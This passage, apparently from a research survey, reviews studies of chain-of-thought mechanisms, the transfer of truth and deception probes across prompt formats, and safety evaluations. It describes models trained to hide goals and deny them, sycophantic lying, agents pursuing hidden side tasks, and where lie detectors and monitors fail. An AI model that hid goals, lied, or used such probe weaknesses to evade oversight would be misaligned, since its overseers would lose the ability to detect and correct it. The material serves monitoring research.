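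For each token in the reasoning chain, researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time into a run where the model answers directly, just after "The answer is". No single head made much difference. They then grouped the chain's tokens by part of speech, picked the three most effective heads for each group and patched all of these heads together. The average difference between the output probabilities of the direct run and the chain run fell from 0.39 to 0.24, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69. Patching in states from a different problem's chain had a weaker effect in the same direction, and random vectors did not reproduce the effect. Part of what the heads carry is therefore not specific to the problem, and it could be as general as "a number comes next".

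The ablations are more informative about shared computation. Dura and colleagues switched off the selected heads in three settings, including a bare equation such as "14 + 312 =". The table gives the number of correct answers out of 32.

| Heads switched off | Bare equation | Direct answer | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Selected using states from the chain | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Selected using random vectors | 6 | 2 | 4 |
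| Chosen at random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Removing the heads selected from the chain of thought also hurt performance on bare equations, while removing random heads did not. This supports the idea that step-by-step reasoning reuses parts of the model that do arithmetic in a single pass. There is no such evidence for direct answers to word problems, where removing the selected heads caused only one more error than removing random heads.

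The fall from 21 to 0 may be so large partly because the heads stay off for every token of the chain, and one bad step can spoil the rest. Some chains failed because the model never reached a final answer or confused the example with the question. Ablating the heads that Dura and colleagues selected with random vectors also did more harm than ablating randomly chosen heads, which suggests that the selection method partly picks out heads that are easy to disrupt. Dura and colleagues describe the result as a set of overlapping support functions, not as a circuit for reasoning alone.

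### Can states from a chain improve a direct answer?

If chains and direct answers share a computation, a state from the middle of a chain might help a direct run to finish it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested this on 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles, film recommendations and spotting sarcasm. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each question, the method has five steps:

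1. Have the model write a chain, and save the residual stream at every chain token in a late layer.
2. Run the prompt that asks for only the answer, and replace the state at its last token with one of the saved states.
3. Let the model continue. If the answer is correct, label the saved state *recovering*. Otherwise, label it *failed*.
4. Average the question's recovering states to get c⁺ and its failed states to get c⁻, and compute the direction d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻.
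5. Run the direct prompt again and rotate the state at its last token to point along d, without changing its length.

Subtracting half of c⁻ emphasises what distinguishes the two groups. For example, if c⁺ were (4, 3) and c⁻ were (4, 1), d would be (2, 2.5), which is larger in the second component, where the averages differ. The table gives the results, averaged over the 25 tasks.

| Condition | Llama accuracy | Llama tokens written | Qwen accuracy | Qwen tokens written |
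|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Direct prompt, rotated to c⁺ | 80% | 17 | 82% | 18 |
| Direct prompt, rotated to d | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
| Direct prompt, rotated to c⁻ | 9% | 4 | 16% | 6 |
| Direct prompt, rotated to the task's average d | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |

A single change to one state made direct prompting more accurate than the chain that the change was derived from. On questions that the model got wrong both with and without a chain, rotating the state to direction d gave the right answer to 64% of the questions for Llama and 70% for Qwen. Averaging the directions over a whole task removed the benefit. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that for most questions, the model's state space contains a direction that leads to the correct answer, and that writing the full chain isn't the shortest way to reach it.

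Step 3 uses the correct answer to choose the states, so the results don't establish that the chain and the direct prompt share a computation that the direct prompt fails to start. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "True". Some of the saved states will make the direct prompt produce "True" and others "False", perhaps for reasons unrelated to the problem. The average of the first group will then be a direction for saying "True", and rotating to it will give the right answer even if no reasoning has taken place. The comparison with the chain is also unfair, because the chain had no access to the correct answer.

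Mehrafarin and Konstas included several controls:

- **Position in the chain.** A probe could tell recovering states from failed ones just by detecting how early they occur. To check, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. In Llama, the real probe scored 0.84 and the control 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, so position explains little.
- **Other tasks.** Probes trained on one task still worked on others, but much less well, with an average of 0.66 in Llama and 0.63 in Qwen. Recovering states therefore have something in common beyond a particular answer.
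- **Length of the state.** Replacing the state with a vector along d worked about equally well when the vector was half its usual length or four times as long. The direction matters, then, and not the strength.
- **The same chain's failed states.** Rotating to c⁻ made accuracy much worse, so inserting any state from the chain isn't enough.

None of these controls removes the answer from the direction. The task average would also fail if the directions carried the answers, because "True" for one question and "False" for another would cancel out. When the researchers trained a model to predict d from the direct prompt alone, without the chain or the correct answer, accuracy stayed at the level of the direct prompt. A more decisive control would apply the same procedure to a chosen *wrong* answer. If those directions led to the wrong answer about as often as the originals lead to the right one,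 the selection would explain most of the gain.

Some tasks look very much like cases of carrying the answer. On logical expressions that are either true or false, the rotated models scored 100% while writing only two or three tokens. Only a few layers remained between the rotation and the first of those tokens, leaving little room for further reasoning.

On arithmetic, the models did more than retrieve an answer. Llama wrote an average of 39 tokens for GSM8K and 55 for multistep arithmetic, including brief working. In one example, the model answered 121 when prompted directly, but in the rotated run it wrote that it should add $21 and $50 and got $71. The earlier GSM8K study by Mehrafarin and colleagues also counts against the simplest version of the objection, that chain states work because they store the final answer. If that were so, the latest states should work best, but in Llama, patches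 from the first quarter of the chain succeeded 33.6% of the time and those from the last quarter 22.0%. Patches from states at verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for states at the results of calculations.

Those figures could also be explained by the patch making the model start writing steps. The model uses a state from a chain to choose the chain's next word. Placed at the end of the direct prompt, that state may lead the model to write that word instead of a number and then carry on reasoning. In Qwen, patching on GSM8K worked best at the last layer, where it succeeded 35.3% of the time. No layers come after it, so a patch there can only work by changing the first token. Random vectors of the same length reproduced only 20.7% of the successful patches.

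The task averages, which are directions averaged over many questions, support the same conclusion. They helped on the two tasks where written working matters most. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 9% to 32% in Llama and from 20% to 44% in Qwen. On multistep arithmetic, it rose from 0% to 48% in Llama and from 2% to 44% in Qwen. An averaged direction can't contain the answer to each question, so it may have helped by making the model start with a step.

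Each explanation probably applies to a different task. The direction may supply the answer in the true-or-false task and turn a direct answer into a short chain in the arithmetic task. Neither effect would show that a direct answer normally uses the same computation as the chain. The results are better evidence that most of a chain's words are unnecessary and that some arithmetic still needs a few written steps.

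### When does the written chain determine the answer?

A model can write a chain of thought without depending on it. To measure this, Jia and Mu took a model's correct solutions, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model might ignore the error, explicitly correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. Only the last outcome shows that the altered text determined the answer.

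The experiments used GSM8K, exam questions from MMLU, and harder reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Each cell in the table gives the share of continuations that followed the error, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
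| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

In Gemma and Llama, the harder the task was for the model, the more often it followed the error. The same pattern appeared across MMLU subjects, which all use the same format. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. Errors early in the chain also had more influence than late ones. The third model, which was trained on a reasoning model's outputs, followed fewer errors overall and didn't show the same steady trend.

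The benchmarks differ in the type of edit as well as in difficulty. Jia and Mu had changed numbers in GSM8K but inserted false statements in the other two, so they also ran the missing combinations of benchmark and edit on Gemma.

| Kind of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error had more effect on the harder task. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation explained by a statistical model of all the Gemma results, but this figure understates how much the kind of error mattered. On multistep arithmetic, a changed number was more than three times as likely to affect the answer as a false statement was, presumably because changing a number interferes directly with the calculation.

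The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high as well. In a random sample, human annotators agreed that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The annotators' figures were 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the three benchmarks stays the same.

A model can ignore an error in one step of its reasoning chain and still need the chain to reach the answer. Llama ignored 79.7% of the errors in GSM8K, but Mehrafarin and colleagues found that it could answer only 8.7% of these problems without a chain, so it usually can't have had the final answer before it began to write. It probably recalculated the damaged step from the question and the earlier steps, then continued the chain from there.

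On harder problems, the model is less able to recalculate and relies more on what it has already written. This agrees with Dutta and colleagues' account, in which the model draws on parallel sources and can use the question to compensate for a faulty chain when the problem is easy enough. Jia and Mu state that they tested only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the internal computation. A chain could completely determine the answer and still leave out how the model produced each step.

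### Reasoning models with thinking switched on and off

Recent reasoning models allow a cleaner comparison. They are trained to write a long stretch of "thinking" before a reply, and many let the user turn it off, which leaves the weights the same and hardly changes the prompt.

Turning thinking off doesn't guarantee a direct answer. *HyperThink* (2026) points out that a model in this mode can still work through a problem step by step in its visible reply. Some commercial models also have no setting that turns thinking off completely. According to *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash still uses a small amount of reasoning at its lowest setting.

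The effect of step-by-step thinking on performance varies. On tasks about the letters in a word or string, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when given one example, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models judge sources, and none of them distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones any better with thinking on. The paper concludes that this weakness is present before the reasoning begins. That would be consistent with the two modes sharing an early computation, but equal performance can't establish that they do.

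Evidence from inside the models is still limited. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) extracted circuits from Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off and found that they largely overlap. With thinking off, the model used a wider range of attention heads. Some of the additional heads seem to hurt performance, because ablating a subset of them improved results on several benchmarks, but it also lowered a score on a difficult mathematics competition from 30 to 20. The overlap suggests that thinking doesn't activate a separate reasoning module, but circuits for unrelated tasks can also overlap heavily.

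In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model works differently when it reasons step by step than when it answers directly. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each mode of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and looked at the 100 tokens that activated the main features most strongly. With thinking on, a single feature accounted for 82% of these tokens on easy mathematics problems and 100% on hard ones. With thinking off, the leading feature's share rose from 37% on easy problems to 100% on hard ones. They interpret this as a stable process with thinking on and one that adapts to difficulty with thinking off.

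The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because one feature dominates in both modes on hard problems. Cheng and colleagues also trained the two autoencoders with different settings and amounts of text, so some of the difference may come from the autoencoders rather than the model. The autoencoders have different dictionaries, so we can't tell from the feature numbers whether the leading feature in one mode corresponds to any feature in the other.

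Cheng and colleagues also suppressed three of the most active features while the model was thinking. The model became worse at formatting its mathematics and final answers, and suppressing one of the features made it write longer, more repetitive text. These features may have more to do with writing in the style of a solution than with solving the problem. Because the researchers intervened only while the model was thinking, the experiment can't show whether the model's direct answers depend on the same features.

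## Do probes and other interpretability audits carry over between prompts?

An interpretability audit examines a model's internal states for information its answers may not show, such as whether the model represents what it is writing as false. Auditors usually develop an audit on one set of prompts and then use it on others. For example, they might train a probe on plain statements such as "Cairo is the capital of Egypt" and then use it to monitor a chat assistant.

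A probe scores an internal state by how far it lies along a learned direction, and flags the state if the score crosses a threshold. For a result from prompt format A to hold for format B, the direction must still encode the property being probed for, so that states with the property score higher than states without it, and the threshold must still fall between the two groups. These conditions are enough for a monitor that only raises alarms, but an auditor who wants to explain or change the model's behaviour through the direction also needs the model to still use it when producing its output.

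In this invented example, each state has two numbers. A probe trained on format A classifies a statement as true if the first number is above 1.

| Prompt | State for a true statement | State for a false statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | The probe is right about both |
| B, truth encoded elsewhere | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | Both statements score 0 |
| B, all scores raised | (5, 0) | (3, 0) | The order is right, but the probe calls both true |
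| B, truth encoded twice | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | The probe is right about both, but if later layers read only the second number, changing the first has no effect |

### How a truth probe works

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They ran the model on each statement and recorded the residual stream h at the last token of one layer. They then subtracted the average state μ and fitted a vector w so that

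p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

came out close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and w is the *truth direction*. They trained on 70% of the statements and tested on the rest. A deception probe works the same way, with honest and deceptive replies in place of true and false statements. In both cases the fit finds whatever separates the two groups in the training data, which may not be truth or honesty.

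The usual measure of success is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

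An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Below 0.5, the probe ranks statements backwards, and reversing its sign would turn an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8. Poulis and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The states contained relevant information, but an auditor without labelled negated statements wouldn't know to reverse the probe. AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, even if every statement then counts as true.

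### An added instruction changes the direction

Poulis and colleagues trained one set of probes on bare statements and another on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the truth directions found by the two sets were almost orthogonal. Probes trained with different instructions had closely aligned directions, so whether the prompt asked for a judgement at all mattered much more than how the question was worded.

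The bare-statement probes often failed on the prompts with a question. AUROC fell sharply in some layers for simple facts and their negations. It was much lower across all layers for counting tasks, such as judging whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. Probes for arithmetic lost only some of their performance.

The instruction also improved transfer between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual tasks without an instruction and 1.0 with one. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly without an instruction but reached 0.96 with one. Perhaps the question makes the model compute a yes-or-no answer for both sums and facts, and the probe detects that answer. None of the instructions made the probes work on harder tasks, such as longer counts.

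*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found a similar dependence in probes for *evaluation awareness*, a model's sense that someone is testing it. Each probe is a direction, computed by subtracting the model's average internal state on prompts that suggest ordinary use from its average on prompts that announce a test. Noël kept the task text the same and combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs averaged 0.37.

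Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and evaluation awareness ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the framing, so the choice of framing could reverse a conclusion about whether larger models are more aware of being evaluated. The standard test set is also a problem, because a classifier that only counted words could separate its test items from its ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.993. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) proposes avoiding this confound by presenting both test questions and ordinary requests in both benchmark and casual formats.

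### Is there one truth direction or many?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues concluded in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) that truth directions are specific to a task. They trained probes on seven question sets, covering trivia, biology and mathematics, to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. Probes transferred among the trivia sets but mostly failed elsewhere. Neither training on six sets nor taking any weighted sum of the six separate directions produced a probe that worked well on the seventh.

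Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that probes trained on plain statements carried over to questions in Llama-3.1-8B, including multiple-choice questions, with or without demonstrations. Demonstrations generally improved the probes' accuracy, and accuracy changed little when three of the five were wrong. Whether probes trained on affirmative statements worked on negated ones depended on the model. They failed for all six topics in Llama-2-7B but worked for all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

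The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, while Azizian and colleagues compared each probe with one trained on the target task. Azizian and colleagues also described cosine similarities below 0.5 as near-orthogonal, although 0.5 corresponds to an angle of only 60 degrees.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that general and specific truth directions coexist in the same model. They trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four, but the results were different for two kinds of lying.

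In *sycophantic lying*, the model changes its answer to match the user's. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions on their own, then asked them again with a user who claimed expertise and proposed an answer. In *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these two datasets.

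A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. The labels help explain why this is so far below chance. The "lies" in that dataset are true statements, so a probe that partly learned literal truth would rank ordinary statements backwards. The sycophancy result can also be read differently, because an expert's opinion is evidence. A model that adopts it may have changed its assessment, in which case a lie detector should not flag its answer.

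A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them. This doesn't contradict the results of Azizian and colleagues, who left the target task out of training. When they included all seven tasks, the joint probe did only slightly worse than the specialised ones. Both results fit the rule that a jointly trained probe works on the kinds of prompt in its training data and needs a separate test on any others.

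Ying and colleagues also found a better way to predict transfer than ordinary cosine similarity. Their measure weights each direction by how much the test states vary along it:

similarity(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)],

where Σ is the covariance of the test states. For example, take the invented probes (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their cosine similarity is −0.98, so they look like opposites. But if the states have a variance of 100 along the first number and 0.01 along the second, the weighted similarity is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98, and the probes give nearly the same scores. The weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Near-orthogonal directions are therefore weak evidence that a probe will fail.

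Post-training made sycophancy harder to detect with a truth probe. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, it fell to 0.62 and 0.59. An audit of a base model may therefore not hold for the chat model built from it, even on the same questions. Ying and colleagues suggest this separation between sycophantic lying and other kinds of truth could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they didn't test whether it causes the behaviour.

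### Existing lie detectors in role-play and chat

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight published detectors on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The paper defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as its default assistant. By another definition, a model in character isn't lying, but the user still reads a false statement.

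In the original data, false answers followed a character prompt and true answers followed an assistant prompt, so a detector could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the *same* character prompt. A further test set paired true answers that broke an instruction with false answers that followed it. For example, when the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the detector had to rank the correct but wrongly formatted "(13)" above "[11]".

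The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Detector's training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
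| 129,776 honest and dishonest chat replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New detector | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first two rows show the effect of chat format most directly. Putting the same statements into a chat template raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.90, though von Klinski and colleagues also moved the reading to the token that ends the reply. The "Did you lie?" detector (Cooney, Africa and Irving, *Did you lie?*, 2026) dropped from 0.90 to 0.33 when both answers followed the same prompt. On the obedience test, all but one of the existing detectors ranked the answers backwards, and the remaining one did so on two of the study's four other tests.

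To fix this, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the prompt orders the model to answer incorrectly, so that true answers are disobedient. The new detector's perfect score on the obedience test is expected, because they designed it to pass that test. Its result on the characters is better evidence, because its training data contained no role-play. But hidden confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" detector was almost perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but its AUROC was 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

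### When the readout fails but the information remains

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why an AUROC near 0 doesn't imply that the model has hidden or lost the truth. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The ally and rival prompts differ by one word.

A probe trained only on ally prompts can't distinguish the true bit from the answer that the game requires, because they are always the same. On rival prompts they are opposites, so

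AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

In a version of Gemma-2-9B that Jayabahu trained to play the game, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival prompts, so it detected the required answer almost perfectly. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same states, which means the true bit could still be read from them.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so separating the two labels may not account for all of the improvement. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the probe could have been reading a stored copy. Jayabahu tested this by making the model work out the bit from a comparison of two quantities. In one model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of prompt was at chance until layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is hard to explain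 by copying.

Retraining a probe for each prompt can also create differences that aren't in the model. Jayabahu tested 14 system prompt variants on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes retrained on each variant's ally prompts had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival prompts, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one variant, both probes were perfectly accurate on ally prompts, but on rival prompts the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. Testing the retrained probe on more ally prompts would not have revealed the problem.

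### Thresholds and recalibration

A probe can rank answers correctly in a new format and still give too many false alarms or miss too many cases. Cooney, Africa and Irving could reproduce an earlier deception probe's reported performance only by setting the threshold as its code did, from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. They add that the probe's developers had warned that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly change how many deceptive replies it caught.

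The obvious remedy is to recalibrate the probe's threshold. *Conformal prediction* does this using examples with known labels. A false positive here is a wrong answer that the probe accepts as correct. To limit false positives to 30%, the method sets the threshold at a score that no more than about 30% of known wrong answers exceed. Azizian and colleagues tried this on tasks left out of the probe's training. Recall is the share of correct answers that the probe accepts.

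| Threshold | Average false positive rate | 80th percentile of false positive rates | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal, adapted to multiple tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Ordinary recalibration met the 30% target on average but not on every task. The cautious version met it more reliably but rejected about three-quarters of the correct answers. The guarantee assumes that scores on the new task resemble those on the calibration tasks, which may not hold when the format changes. Labelled examples from the new format would remove this problem. Even then, moving the threshold doesn't change the ranking, so it can't fix a probe whose direction no longer encodes the property.

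A probe can be useful without perfect calibration. Bao and colleagues used one to filter a model's answers to trivia questions. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% before filtering. More than a third of the accepted answers were still wrong.

### Training on more kinds of prompt

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the strongest results for broad training. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including chats, deception games and tool use, then tested them on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. In one set of test environments, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. In another, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These changes of format are much larger than adding a question,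 and the agents wrote their own transcripts.

Performance improved as the training set grew, up to its full size. But every smaller set drew equally from all 28 sources, so this shows that more examples help and doesn't test whether more formats do. The role-play results suggest that the choice of examples matters more than their number. The detector trained on 129,776 chat replies did worst on the obedience test, and von Klinski and colleagues fixed that weakness by adding one well-chosen format.

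Hollinsworth and colleagues also added the same question to the end of every transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compared the probe's score after the answer "Yes" with its score after "No". If a long coding transcript raises both scores by 3, their difference stays the same, which should help a threshold carry over. However, when they compared this method with other monitors at a 1% false positive rate, they set each threshold on the test data, so the comparison doesn't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would have worked.

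A common question doesn't help every model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a similar exchange either had no effect or raised AUROC in Llama models, depending on the dataset, but slightly to moderately reduced it in Qwen models. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the choice of question changed AUROC by up to 0.33 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model, but by at most 0.06 in Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more.

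Other researchers prefer several narrow probes to one broad one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, matched probes to types of deception, which raised AUROC by 0.108 on average and from 0.374 to 0.697 on one dataset. However, the auditor must know which type of deception to expect, and an AUROC of 0.697 is still too low to detect deception reliably.

Even a good probe can miss a problem if the auditor's prompt doesn't trigger it. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, when the system prompt said the user was an enterprise customer, and to deny this goal when asked. Their probe separated these false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. When the system prompt said the user was on the free tier, the model also denied the goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The probe may well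 have been right not to flag the others, since the model had learned to behave normally with free users, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have missed the goal.

### Can auditors find a direction that doesn't depend on format?

One approach is to average over many prompts. Noël estimates that comparing models on evaluation awareness would take at least nine framings, if the models differ as much as published results imply. With the smaller differences Noël measured in the Qwen2.5 models, adding more framings alone would never have been enough. Only 27% of the variation in the probe directions was common to all the framings, so an average would discard most of what any single probe had learned.

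The joint probes of Ying and colleagues go further, since one direction works for every kind of truth and lying they tested. But this direction might only add up several specific signals, a possibility Ying and colleagues consider. If ordinary prompts encoded truth in the first number of the model's internal state and role-play prompts encoded it in the second, a probe that summed the two numbers would work on both kinds of prompt, even though the model had no general representation of truth.

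Domain-specific and general truth directions can affect a model's answers differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues took directions learned mainly from true and false statements and added them to the model's states while it answered factual questions. Most of the specific directions increased the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, by 0.05 on average in log-probability, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, but they suggest that a direction can be good at detecting falsehoods across domains without being good at preventing them.

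Two other experiments found the same gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. In Jayabahu's trained version of Gemma, adding the direction that predicted the secret bit perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) compared the features that a truth probe weights most with those that affect the answers of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features important to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

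Audits based on attention heads or circuits have similar limits. A monitor that tracks only the top function vector heads found with demonstrations would miss most of the top heads found with instructions, and many circuits were less faithful on another version of the same task. Opiełka and colleagues' concept vectors changed less with format than function vectors did, but they also had weaker effects on the answer. An auditor who wants both a reliable reading and a way to change the model's behaviour may therefore need two different directions, and would have to test the one used to change behaviour by intervening in each format where it matters.

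## Do safety evaluation results carry over to deployment?

A safety evaluation gives a model a fixed set of prompts and counts the acceptable responses. In deployment, the model gets other prompts, often from a program that calls it many times for one task. Comparing the scores from the two settings doesn't show whether the model has switched mechanism, because the score can stay the same or change whether or not the mechanism does.

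A model's refusal rate could fall from 100% to 0% with no change of mechanism. Consider a hypothetical model that adds up the signs that a request is harmful and refuses when the total exceeds 1. In a chat, each request in a harmful set totals 1.1, so the model refuses them all. Inside a long agent prompt, the surrounding text weakens every sign a little, so each request totals 0.9 and the model refuses none. In a real, though harmless, case, accuracy on Yang and colleagues' antonym prompts varied fourfold between wordings that apparently used the same heads.

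SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example of the opposite case, in which the behaviour is the same but the mechanism differs. This OpenAI model can refuse requests itself, and separate classifiers can block requests about biology. With all production safeguards on, every variant refused a test about evading biological screening. Turning off the classifiers, in effect an ablation of part of the system, showed that an early variant rarely refused on its own. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. An evaluator who tested only the production system would have recorded the same result before and after the fix, and would have missed that the classifiers were probably responsible for most of the early variant's refusals.

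Equal scores on one test are also weak evidence that models will behave alike on another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. The researchers trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and scored the 104 resulting models on both the field's usual eight-question test and a 3,202-item test of eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. For the larger test, they measured each change on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 is the worst possible rate.

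Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The median of each pair's largest difference was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when Domingues and colleagues resampled the items for a single model. Models trained on one insecure-code dataset averaged zero on the eight questions, but their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Scores on the eight questions did track the overall amount of misalignment fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. These comparisons are between different models, but the same limit applies to one model in two configurations, because a score covers only the behaviour that the items test.

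### The same questions in two formats

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much the answer format affects safety scores. Five models answered 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. They answered each version once directly and once through a procedure that asked the full question three times and combined the answers in a fourth call, which gave 4,400 responses in total. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers across both methods, with differences calculated before rounding.

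| Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

In the sycophancy questions, a user expresses an opinion and the model has to avoid simply agreeing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32.9 points higher without answer options, while GPT-5.2 scored only 2.9 points higher. The top model therefore changed from GPT-5.2, with 57.1% in multiple choice, to Opus, with 75.0% in open-ended answers. Gringras suggests that multiple choice might encourage sycophancy by displaying the sycophantic answer as an option.

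However, the two formats also had different scoring methods. A program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open-ended ones. If the judge accepts a vague reply that the answer key would have counted as agreement, the score rises without any change in behaviour. Gringras stresses that the gaps reflect the whole testing procedure and aren't evidence of a change in the model's underlying safety. They don't rule out such a change either, because the experiment changed the format and the scoring together.

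Some checks suggest that the scoring problem is limited. An audit of 30 open-ended answers about bias found none that the judge had passed too leniently. On general knowledge, open-ended answers scored lower than multiple-choice ones, so the judge wasn't lenient on every set of questions, although each set had its own judging rules. Some of the general-knowledge questions also made no sense without their options, and removing three of these cut the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points when the models answered directly.

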